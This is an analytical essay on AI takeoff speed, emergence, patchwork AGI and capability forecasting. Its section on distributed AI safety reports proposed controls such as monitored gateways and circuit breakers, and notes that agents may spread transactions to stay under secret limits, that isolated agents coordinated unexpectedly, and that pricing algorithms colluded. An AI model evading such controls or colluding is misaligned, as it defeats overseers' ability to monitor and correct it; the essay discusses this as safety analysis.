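Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) argues that intelligence, like physical strength, is a bundle of correlated abilities. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between the strength of people's two hands. We can say that Einstein was smarter than a toddler, even though we can't say whether he was smarter than Beethoven. Strength would lead to more strength if somebody locked steroids in a box that only a strong person could open, so an intelligence explosion doesn't require anything mysterious either.

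As Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe about IQ tests, abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in AI. The essay's better argument for AI is that larger networks with more training data have improved at many tasks at once. For example, GPT-4 beats GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT. This is good evidence of a common cause, though, as Pachocki says, abilities that are easy to measure generally improve faster.

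### A short recipe and an intricate product

Language models are a hard case for both sides because they are simple in one way and extremely complicated in another. Training begins with a network of random numbers. The network predicts the next word in some text, and the training program adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely. The program repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Later stages reward the model for useful answers or completing tasks.

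A trained model is far more complicated than the procedure that trains it. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who traced how a model produced its answers and found "massive complexity" even in relatively simple contexts. The researchers thought that only an overwhelmingly large causal diagram could describe the mechanisms faithfully. Whether intelligence seems to be one mechanism or a vast number of parts may therefore depend on whether someone looks at the training procedure or inside the trained model.

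A complex process can also produce a simple product. The inverse square law fits on one line, but people needed centuries of astronomy to find it. Cyc's process and product were both complex, since people had to enter each fact themselves.

A hard takeoff needs a process that AI can improve and run quickly, but the resulting system can be complex. If an AI finds a better way to train its successor, training can rearrange billions of connections without anyone knowing what each one does. Sapience may therefore require many different systems working together, as in the integration claim's second premise, and a project might still produce all of them in one training run. The premise would count against a hard takeoff only if somebody also had to build and connect the systems separately.

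An intricate product is still harder to check, and harder to modify without retraining the whole network.

Training is also less simple than it looks, because much of the complexity comes from the data. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-in" emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex behaviour comes from simple parts following simple rules, as with molecules in a fluid. A language model learns from much of what people have written, which took them thousands of years to work out. A short training program therefore doesn't show that intelligence has a short explanation. To go far beyond people, AI would need another source of knowledge, such as its own experiments.

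The training procedure has also acquired many parts, and according to Lambert it is getting more complicated. This is very close to what Hanson expected, except that the details are in the training procedure rather than the finished mind. Even thousands of small insights may not take long to find if AI can search for them. Karpathy's experiment produced 20 useful changes in about 700 attempts. At that rate, a thousand would take about 35,000 attempts, which is far too many for a small human team but might be manageable for a large data centre. That experiment used small models, though, and the rate would probably fall as the easy improvements ran out. If each attempt required a full-sized training run, a search on that scale could take far longer than a hard takeoff allows.

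## Whether sapience must emerge from unregulated integration

A single training run can produce a system with a huge number of interdependent parts, so a mind's need for many parts doesn't by itself rule out a hard takeoff. The integration claim also requires that sapience emerges only if nobody regulates how the parts connect. A possible defence is that nobody can specify the necessary connections in advance, and that any rule limiting connections will remove some of the necessary ones. The strength of this defence depends partly on what "emerges" means.

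### Three meanings of "emergent"

A cup of water can be transparent, although a single water molecule can't. Bedau (2002), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls this nominal emergence, where a whole has a kind of property that its parts could not have. The integration claim's first premise, that a whole can be sapient although none of its parts is, requires only nominal emergence. That makes the premise easy to accept but uninformative, since even file cabinets and decks of cards have properties that their parts lack, as Chalmers (2002) notes in *Varieties of Emergence*.

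Strong emergence is much more demanding. Chalmers calls a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from all the truths about the lower level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes a similar 1925 definition by C. D. Broad, who thought that nobody could deduce the whole's characteristic properties from complete knowledge of its parts, alone or in other combinations.

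Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence, and Bedau sees no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in current science. Sapience doesn't require feeling, so Chalmers's example doesn't cover it. Even if sapience were strongly emergent, it would still be repeatable. Chalmers finds it plausible that duplicating a brain's physical state would also duplicate its conscious state, so anyone who rebuilt the same arrangement would get the same property.

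Weak emergence lies between these two. For Chalmers, a weakly emergent property is one we would not expect from the lower-level rules, so whether a property qualifies depends partly on the observer. Bedau avoids this dependence by calling a property weakly emergent if it follows from the facts about the parts but can be derived from them only by step-by-step simulation. Wolfram calls systems with such properties computationally irreducible.

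Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, expands wildly and throws off smaller patterns that glide away. According to Bedau, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps. If the rule instead brought every cell to life at the next step, we could tell what would happen without running it, so nothing about the grid would be weakly emergent.

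Weak emergence is the most plausible reading of the integration claim. On this reading, developers can't work out in advance whether a set of connected systems will be sapient, but they can connect the systems and find out.

The Game of Life also shows that emergence is compatible with strict rules about connections. Each cell responds only to its own state and its eight neighbours. Yet some patterns work as logic gates, and Conway proved that these can form a computer that can run any algorithm.

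Small changes to the rule make the game much duller. Bedau ran three versions from the same random arrangement of cells. Under Conway's rule, the pattern was still changing after 700 steps. When living cells needed exactly three living neighbours to survive, the pattern collapsed within 14 steps to seven small patterns that either stood still or blinked. When birth and survival both required exactly two living neighbours, a random "slime" of cells grew without end. So the emergence of anything interesting may depend on having the right rule rather than on having no rule.

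### Whether "emergence" explains anything

In *The Futility of Emergence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky complains that people use "emergence" as if it were an explanation. Everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller things, so calling a market crash emergent tells us little more than that it isn't a quark. He accepts saying that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows. But saying only that intelligence is emergent yields no new predictions about how minds behave. He suggests deleting the word from a sentence and checking whether its meaning changes.

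*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that the word "emergent" does add something. Calling consciousness an emergent phenomenon, and not just a phenomenon, means that it arises from simpler things that aren't conscious. In the discussion of *Is Emergence Magic?*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, one commenter adds that the word excludes some explanations, such as central control or conscious design. Another commenter searched for "the power of emergence" and quickly found an interview in which Steven Johnson, who wrote a book on the subject, called emergence "something magical". Johnson may have been speaking loosely, but some people evidently do talk about emergence in the way Yudkowsky criticised.

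Bedau's definition is a better reply because it distinguishes emergent outcomes from others. The fate of the R pentomino is weakly emergent, but the fate of a grid where every cell comes to life is not. Yudkowsky could accept this use of the word, since it comes with a detailed model.

The claim that sapience needs unregulated integration doesn't specify which connections produce sapience or how rules would prevent them from forming. Its defenders could therefore say that any system that fails to become sapient was still too regulated, and that any system that succeeds must have some integration that escaped regulation. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance what kind of regulated system would prove them wrong.

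### Undesigned connections and unregulated ones

The strictest way to regulate integration is to design every connection in advance, but a rule can also allow some broad kinds of connection and forbid others. Selection limits integration later, after connections have formed freely, because only the useful ones last.

Nobody chose how the neurons in a human brain connect, but natural selection constrained it. Animals whose brains worked badly tended to leave fewer offspring, so harmful changes in how brains develop tended to die out over generations.

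Training a neural network is also strict, because the network's errors determine how each connection changes. Engineers decide beforehand which parts of the network can pass information to which. In most language models, one such restriction makes learning possible by preventing the network from using later words while it learns to predict the next one. Without it, the network could learn to copy the next word from its input, and training would teach it little else.

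Evolution and training are good evidence that nobody has to design a mind's connections one by one, but not that the connections must be free of rules.

They also create a problem for the integration claim's fourth premise, that a project could produce sapience on schedule only by deciding in advance which connections the systems form. An AI developer chooses the general structure and the measure of success, and training determines the connections. If this counts as regulation, then regulated integration has already produced very capable and general systems, which is evidence against the third premise. If it doesn't count, a project can work to a schedule without regulating the connections, and the fourth premise is false. A defender could reply that today's models aren't sapient. That is arguable, but it leaves the human brain as the only example of sapience, and the brain also developed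 under strict selection.

### Whether only a group can be generally intelligent

Antikythera's book chapter *Evolutionary Transition* makes a strong case that general intelligence belongs to groups. A random city dweller is unlikely to prove theorems, hunt game or know how a flush toilet works. In one study, most people couldn't show where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go, even if they cycled often. The chapter concludes that great human achievements are collective, and that humanity is "already collectively superintelligent".

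It places AI in a series of major evolutionary transitions, in which independent things joined to form larger wholes. Single cells became animals, and solitary insects became colonies. The wholes could do things that none of the parts could, but the parts lost much of their freedom, and those that had once reproduced alone could reproduce only as part of the whole. The body controls when its cells divide, and cancer develops when some of them escape that control. The integration in these transitions was therefore regulated, even though nobody designed it.

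The same chapter also considers large language models already general, because they can attempt any task someone can describe. It calls them compressed distillations of humanity's collective intelligence. If that is right, a single system can hold much of what a group took centuries to learn.

Individual people can be broadly competent too. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, all learn from an early age to do nearly everything they need to survive. They can walk into the jungle without tools and come back three days later with baskets of food. No one, Pirahã or not, could build a computer alone, but a person doesn't need to know everything to be generally intelligent.

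Whether general intelligence requires many parts working together depends on what counts as a part. If regions of a brain or a network count, the premise is probably true, but a project can train all the parts together. If only separate agents count, the premise is false, because a single person has general intelligence. The premise would be a much greater obstacle to a project to build a single mind if it were true in this second sense.

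### Whether anyone can specify the connections in advance

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can engineer a mind, because nobody can model one well enough. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument and criticises it. Its main steps are:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. No mathematical model can predict what a complex system will do.
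3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human mind and brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean a system whose behaviour depends on more of its past than the last step or two, and about which averages over time and space lose information. Data from such a system therefore aren't a reliable basis for predicting it, and the errors of an approximate model grow exponentially. Turbulence in a fluid is one of their simplest examples.

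If they are right, no designer could list the connections that a mind needs. But their argument also counts against the integration claim. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible, so on their view joining many software systems without rules would fail too.

Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that the known methods fail. A proof of impossibility would resemble the one for the halting problem, which shows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They have no such proof. They argue that a solution would need a revolution in mathematics at least as great as the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who ruled one out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

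This objection keeps the question open but doesn't supply a method. His objections to the third step are more damaging. AI only has to do the kinds of things a brain does, at a level within the range of human ability, and it doesn't have to copy anybody's brain to do that. People also build things they can't model completely, and Landgrebe and Smith's own examples include steam engines and computers.

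Rapaport thinks they demand too much accuracy as well. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are far less reliable than that. Every model leaves things out, and he argues that thinking depends on this. An animal that tried to take in everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act, so animals' senses filter out most of it and pass on signs of food, danger or a mate. Perfect models may therefore be unnecessary as well as unavailable.

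Recent progress in language models also counts against Landgrebe and Smith. They thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data to train a network that could respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. The models still make mistakes, so they may not meet this standard if it requires perfection, but people don't meet it either.

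Nobody can specify a mind's connections in advance, probably, but training can find them, so this is a much smaller obstacle than it seems.

### Whether every rule removes something necessary

The best argument for unregulated integration is that people don't know which connections matter, so their rules will accidentally forbid some important ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a mind needs 500 particular connections and a rule blocks 1% of all possible connections at random. The chance that all 500 survive is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

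However, this holds only if nothing can replace a blocked connection. If each of the 500 has one equally good substitute, the rule does damage only when it blocks both. The chance of that is 1 in 10,000 for each pair, so the mind has everything it needs about 95% of the time. The argument therefore works only if minds are very fragile. It also works only if nobody tests the rules, since a developer who sees that a rule makes the system worse can drop it.

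Some rules help by limiting harmful interactions. Inhibitory neurons stop other neurons from firing. Drugs that block this inhibition can cause seizures, in which large groups of neurons fire in abnormal synchrony and the person may lose consciousness. Inhibition mostly limits when neurons can affect each other, not which ones are connected, so it isn't quite the kind of rule the integration claim is about. But it shows that a brain can stop thinking because its parts influence each other too freely.

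A firm is a better example for the other side. Employees sometimes protest by working to rule, which means doing only what the official procedures require. Work can then slow down badly, because the firm also depends on favours, shortcuts and informal contacts that aren't in the procedures. Rules that allowed only the official connections would therefore do serious damage. But a large firm with no rules would also struggle, since nobody would know who could spend its money or sign its contracts.

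In a market, nobody decides who will trade with whom, and prices combine information that no single trader has. Yet traders rely on laws about property, contracts and fraud, and some unplanned coordination makes markets work worse. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating directly. A market is also a doubtful model for sapience, because it can find a price for wheat that no trader could have calculated but can't use that ability to think about anything else.

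All of these examples depend on rules, so none shows intelligence emerging from unregulated integration. Developers can lose control over which connections form, as when supposedly isolated AI agents coordinated on a large scale in July 2026. Such a group would support the integration claim only if it developed a general ability that a regulated group of the same agents could not.

### A large gain from designed integration

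Tests that run the same model in different harnesses provide better evidence about deliberate integration. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score also reflects how many actions the player uses compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter lets a model use its developer's methods for managing context, the material available to the model at each step. For Astra, these methods preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

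ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

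The model matters too. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW notes that the lower score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

OpenAI had already investigated Sol's poor results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

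This partly supports the worry about rules, because the rule for discarding reasoning had removed a connection the model needed. But OpenAI found the problem by reading records of the games and fixed it with two settings. One of them, compaction, is also a rule about what one step can pass to the next, so part of the fix was a better rule. According to OpenAI, compaction helped because the model kept more of what it had learned and worked with a less crowded context.

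The experiment is limited evidence about sapience. It connects one model to its own earlier work, not many different systems to each other, and OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning available. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. But the result shows that a deliberately designed connection can produce a very large gain in a general kind of problem-solving.

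### Patchwork AGI and the effect of friction

The recent work closest to the integration claim is by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. They think it may first appear in a patchwork of agents, rather than as the single system developers usually expect. They build on Drexler's model of AI services and are mainly concerned with the safety of groups of agents.

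They give the example of writing a financial analysis:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to find market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D runs code to look for trends in the figures.
4. Agent A combines the results into a report.

The example shows emergence in the nominal sense, because none of the agents could do the whole analysis alone. But the integration is regulated, since Agent A decides who does what. The example also falls far short of AGI. A patchwork AGI would have to combine skills in this way across nearly the whole range of human work, including tasks for which nobody had prepared a division of labour.

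Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to push AI in this direction. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for specialists. Agents could also coordinate more easily than people, because they can exchange information very quickly and one coordinator can deal with all of them without layers of managers. Copies of one model may also have less conflicting aims. But identical copies tend to have the same ideas, as Lambert observes, so the groups that coordinate most easily may have the fewest complementary skills.

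How soon a patchwork AGI appears would depend partly on the cost of deploying and connecting agents, because fewer will connect if that cost is high. Shared technical standards such as the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol reduce the cost by helping agents find and use tools or each other's skills. If it fell almost to zero, businesses might adopt agents so quickly that the network would become much more complex before safety measures were ready, a scenario Tomašev and colleagues call "hyper-adoption". They also note that electricity and information technology at first lowered measured productivity while firms reorganised, and brought large gains only later. A long period with little visible effect from agents would therefore be weak evidence that no large change was coming.

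The change could also be sudden if someone introduced an orchestrator that was better at dividing up tasks and choosing agents and tools. Suppose a task needs 20 handovers between agents, and one failure ruins the result. If each handover works 90% of the time, the group completes about 12% of such tasks. If a new orchestrator raises this to 99%, the group completes about 82%, even though the agents are no cleverer. Real handovers don't fail independently, and agents can often repair mistakes, so the jump would probably be less sharp.

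A company could introduce such an orchestrator on purpose, so the hypothesis allows for unplanned emergence but doesn't require it. This counts against the claim that sapience must emerge from unregulated integration. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could also form without an orchestrator, as agents borrowed or bought skills from each other, and that people might not recognise it immediately. It might even hire people for narrow jobs, such as physical work, while setting all the goals itself.

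They propose that agents should trade with each other in regulated markets, separate from the open internet and from real financial systems, with monitored channels in and out. Every agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent would deposit money that it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay for harm to the rest of the market, such as a high fee for filling a shared database with text that was 95% redundant.

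Some of the rules would restrict connections directly. An agent that runs code could call an agent with access to data only through a slow, monitored gateway. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if agents began to interact unusually fast or one group took too much of the computing power. If the group's abilities started to grow rapidly, overseers could turn off the tools that agents use to modify themselves.

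Tomašev and colleagues admit that many of these proposals still need development. Safety checks cost money and take time, which could put careful agents at a disadvantage. The agents might also interact far too often for people to check what they do.

The plan's proposals support the claim that friction between systems can delay the emergence of general intelligence, since a slow gateway hinders a connection without removing it. They don't support the stronger claim that rules make general intelligence impossible. The plan includes monitoring inside the regulated market for small groups of agents that are turning into an "intelligence core", which would be unnecessary if regulation alone could prevent one.

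The length of the delay would depend on how well the rules held. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed limit, for example by spreading out their transactions to avoid triggering a circuit breaker, so they propose keeping the exact limits secret and changing them over time. Developers who wanted faster progress could also avoid the friction by building better connections between their own agents outside the regulated market.

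## What the claims imply for speed and for predictability

How fast AI improves and how well people can foresee its progress are separate questions, though arguments about takeoff often treat them as one. For example, friction between agents might delay general intelligence by years, but nobody could work out from that when it would arrive.

*Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, a 2024 essay in Understanding AI, concludes that building complex AI systems will still take a large staff and months of work, and that there will be no big discontinuity when AI starts to improve itself. Meta credited 736 people with making its Llama 3.1 models, compared with about 170 for Llama 2, even though it was using its own models to filter and generate training data. These staff numbers support the first conclusion but are little evidence for the second, because hundreds of people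 can work for months and still end up with a model far better than any of them expected.

### Four combinations

Progress can be fast or slow, and people may or may not see it coming.

| | People can foresee it | People can't foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI's abilities grow tenfold in six months, along a curve that forecasters had already drawn | Someone connects existing agents in a new way, and within weeks the group outperforms people at nearly everything |
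| Slow | Each doubling takes a few years, and the dates match the forecasts | Progress stalls for years at a time, until somebody happens on the idea that ends the stall |

Moore's law was fast and foreseeable. Allen and Greaves expected the conceptual breakthroughs they were waiting for to be rare and impossible to schedule, so progress that depended on them would be slow and unpredictable.

Smooth progress can still surprise people, because a curve can steepen without a break and prove wrong anyone who extended the old slope. A jump can also be predictable, for instance if a company announces when it will start using a much larger data centre.

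### Slower growth doesn't improve the forecast

If the complexity objection is right, superintelligence will arrive later. In the growth model's example, a thousandfold rise in software efficiency took 26 months without added complexity, and between 31 months and 28 years with it. Nobody knows how much complexity to assume, so even if we hold everything else in the model constant, the objection replaces a single date with a range of more than 25 years.

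Slow growth also makes it harder to predict when a milestone will be reached. Suppose superintelligence is 30 points above today's best system on some index, but this estimate could be 5 points too high or too low. At 15 points a year, the milestone is two years away, give or take four months. At 3 points a year, it is ten years away, give or take 20 months. Slow growth does make next year's score easier to predict, because it can't be far from this year's.

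More detailed information may not improve forecasts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested yearly forecasts of which technological capabilities would advance, using data from 2005 to 2023. A model given only four facts about each capability's past record did better in most years than one also given 20 indicators describing the products on the market. The larger model also overestimated the probability of the advances it rated most likely. The study covers technology in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

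### Unplanned connections can have sudden effects

Under the integration claim, nobody can schedule sapience, but it could still arrive soon, and even suddenly. A standard result about random networks shows how. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, and pairs of them form links at random. With 250 links, the largest connected group usually has about a dozen members. With 750 links, it has about 580. The large group starts to form when there are about 500 links, an average of one per agent. No link is special and they can form at a steady rate, but the result is abrupt. (A large group of connected agents isn't a mind, so the example shows only that gradual connection can have sudden effects.)

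Someone who knew this result could also predict the jump by counting links, without controlling which links form. So even unregulated integration might be predictable if researchers found the right thing to count. If sapience needs unregulated integration, then no one can plan the connections that produce it, but it would take a further argument to show that no one can forecast their effects.

If a system suddenly became sapient, that wouldn't in itself be a hard takeoff, because the system would still have to get from human level to superintelligence. But if a group of agents became sapient by accident in March and superintelligent by June, that would be a hard takeoff, and the integration claim could still be true.

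People might not notice the first stage. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival, unlike a single system that developers can put through standard tests. They suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. If the change is continuous, they would also track how fast a group's abilities are growing instead of waiting for them to cross a threshold.

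### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They collected dozens of examples in which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better.

One of these was Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it was given only one example. Its developers suspected that its basic design or training objective was the problem, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much training compute, so GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a design flaw.

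Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), traced many of the jumps to the way researchers scored the answers. The arithmetic is the same as for handovers between agents, where one failure ruins the result. If a task has ten equally difficult steps and mistakes are independent, the chance of success is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

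| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose success rate per step improves steadily from 50% to 80% still fails at a multi-step task nearly every time. A later rise from 90% to 99% turns frequent failure into frequent success.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. The share of completely correct answers jumped as the models grew, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that the small models' scores were above zero. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

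Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to get right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that choosing an option is also all-or-nothing. When they instead scored the probability that a family of Google models gave to the correct option, the jumps they had selected to study disappeared.

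Schaeffer and colleagues' argument makes the jumps less mysterious, but the jumps still matter. Somebody who needs all ten steps done correctly gets little use from a model that is right 80% of the time on each step and a lot from one that is right 99% of the time. If AI research also depends on getting many steps right in a row, AI could go from needing constant help to working alone quite suddenly, even though each skill improves gradually. Their argument mainly weakens the claim that nobody could have predicted the jumps, since a researcher who measured the individual steps could have.

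### What later work found

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists four tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English, where performance still rose sharply when models got partial credit.

Chance explains some other sudden jumps in capability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. They then tested the models on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one for models that had learned to add longer numbers and one for those that hadn't. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

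Anyone who trained only one model of each size would instead see a sudden jump at a size that depended partly on luck. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them. They found similar clusters when they partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it each time on multiple-choice questions. A larger version of the model learned the task every time.

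If this also holds for the largest models, developers might be able to predict the odds that the next model will have a given ability, but not whether it will. They can't easily check if it holds, because nobody can afford to train a leading model 80 times.

Forecasts of large models' performance based on small models have a mixed record. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). The other 28 included some with sudden breakthroughs and others where larger models did worse, results were noisy, or there was no trend. Performance on the same task could improve smoothly in one study and erratically in another that used different answer choices or a different model design. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may eventually overcome these problems.

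The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more reliable pattern. Models that predict text equally well tend to have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have foreseen them. This would let a developer infer what a new model can do from an older one that predicts text equally well, but it doesn't help with a model that predicts text better than all earlier ones.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that as models grow, they may at first get better at a task's easy questions and worse at its hard ones. These trends cancel out, so the overall score stays flat until performance on the easy questions has dipped and begun to improve again. Wu and Lo use the separate trends to predict when the overall score will start to rise.

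*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports predicting when individual training runs would develop induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The method used an earlier change inside the network as a warning sign, and gave no false alarms in 18 runs that the researchers had prevented from developing the ability. But an induction head is a small, well-understood mechanism, and nobody has found a comparable warning sign for skill at AI research.

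The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the question as open. Specific abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. In one of its examples, models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when people asked them to work step by step, which didn't require a bigger model.

### How a steady average hides jumps

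Suppose an index averages 40 tests, and each month the best model's score on a different test jumps from 10% to 90%. The index rises steadily by two points a month, even though each test's score changes abruptly. A forecaster could therefore predict the index accurately without knowing which ability would come next.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is more sophisticated than a plain average, but Epoch AI also builds it from nearly 40 benchmarks. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and a straight line fits well. But the steps from one record to the next have been uneven. OpenAI's o1 raised the record by 6 points in December 2024, while GPT-5 Pro raised it by only 0.3 in October 2025. (The uncertainty in each score is often two or three points, so the smallest steps may mean nothing.)

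Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose much more abruptly. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article by QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in between and reduced their number from 50 to 43. But the corrections can't plausibly explain most of the rise.

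During much of this period, the overall index kept rising at its usual pace, from 150 in August 2025 to about 162 in June 2026. A test can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved while general ability grows steadily, because most of its problems may be similarly difficult. Once a model solves almost all of them, the test can no longer measure progress.

### When the trend itself changes

Even a straight-line trend on the index predicts later scores only while its slope stays the same. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Extending the earlier trend for two years would have predicted a gain of about 16 points instead of 30. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

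Anthropic's progress may have sped up again. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's investigation, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's version of the index before October 2025, and about 29 a year afterwards. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the new pace ranged from 1.1 times the old one, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times.

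Few people had predicted a doubling. The blog thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR's time horizons have become harder to use for forecasting. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. To measure it, METR needs tasks that the model completes only about half the time. By 2026, the best models could complete most of METR's tasks, and in May METR called any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

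*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's newer results for public models. METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

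Equal proportional increases in task length may not reflect equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid doublings between two and 30 minutes could look like an acceleration even if ability was growing no faster than before.

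### Forecasts with weak and strong friction

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects friction to be weak. It forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

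The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Its estimates imply a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the earlier *AI 2027* scenario by Lifland and colleagues. The forecast depends heavily on one company's scores and on METR's guess at how much of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues also wrote quickly and allow for modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

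Such forecasts are sensitive to their assumptions. In their previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. A 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in 14 months and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in 28. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would reach a working year in 21 months.

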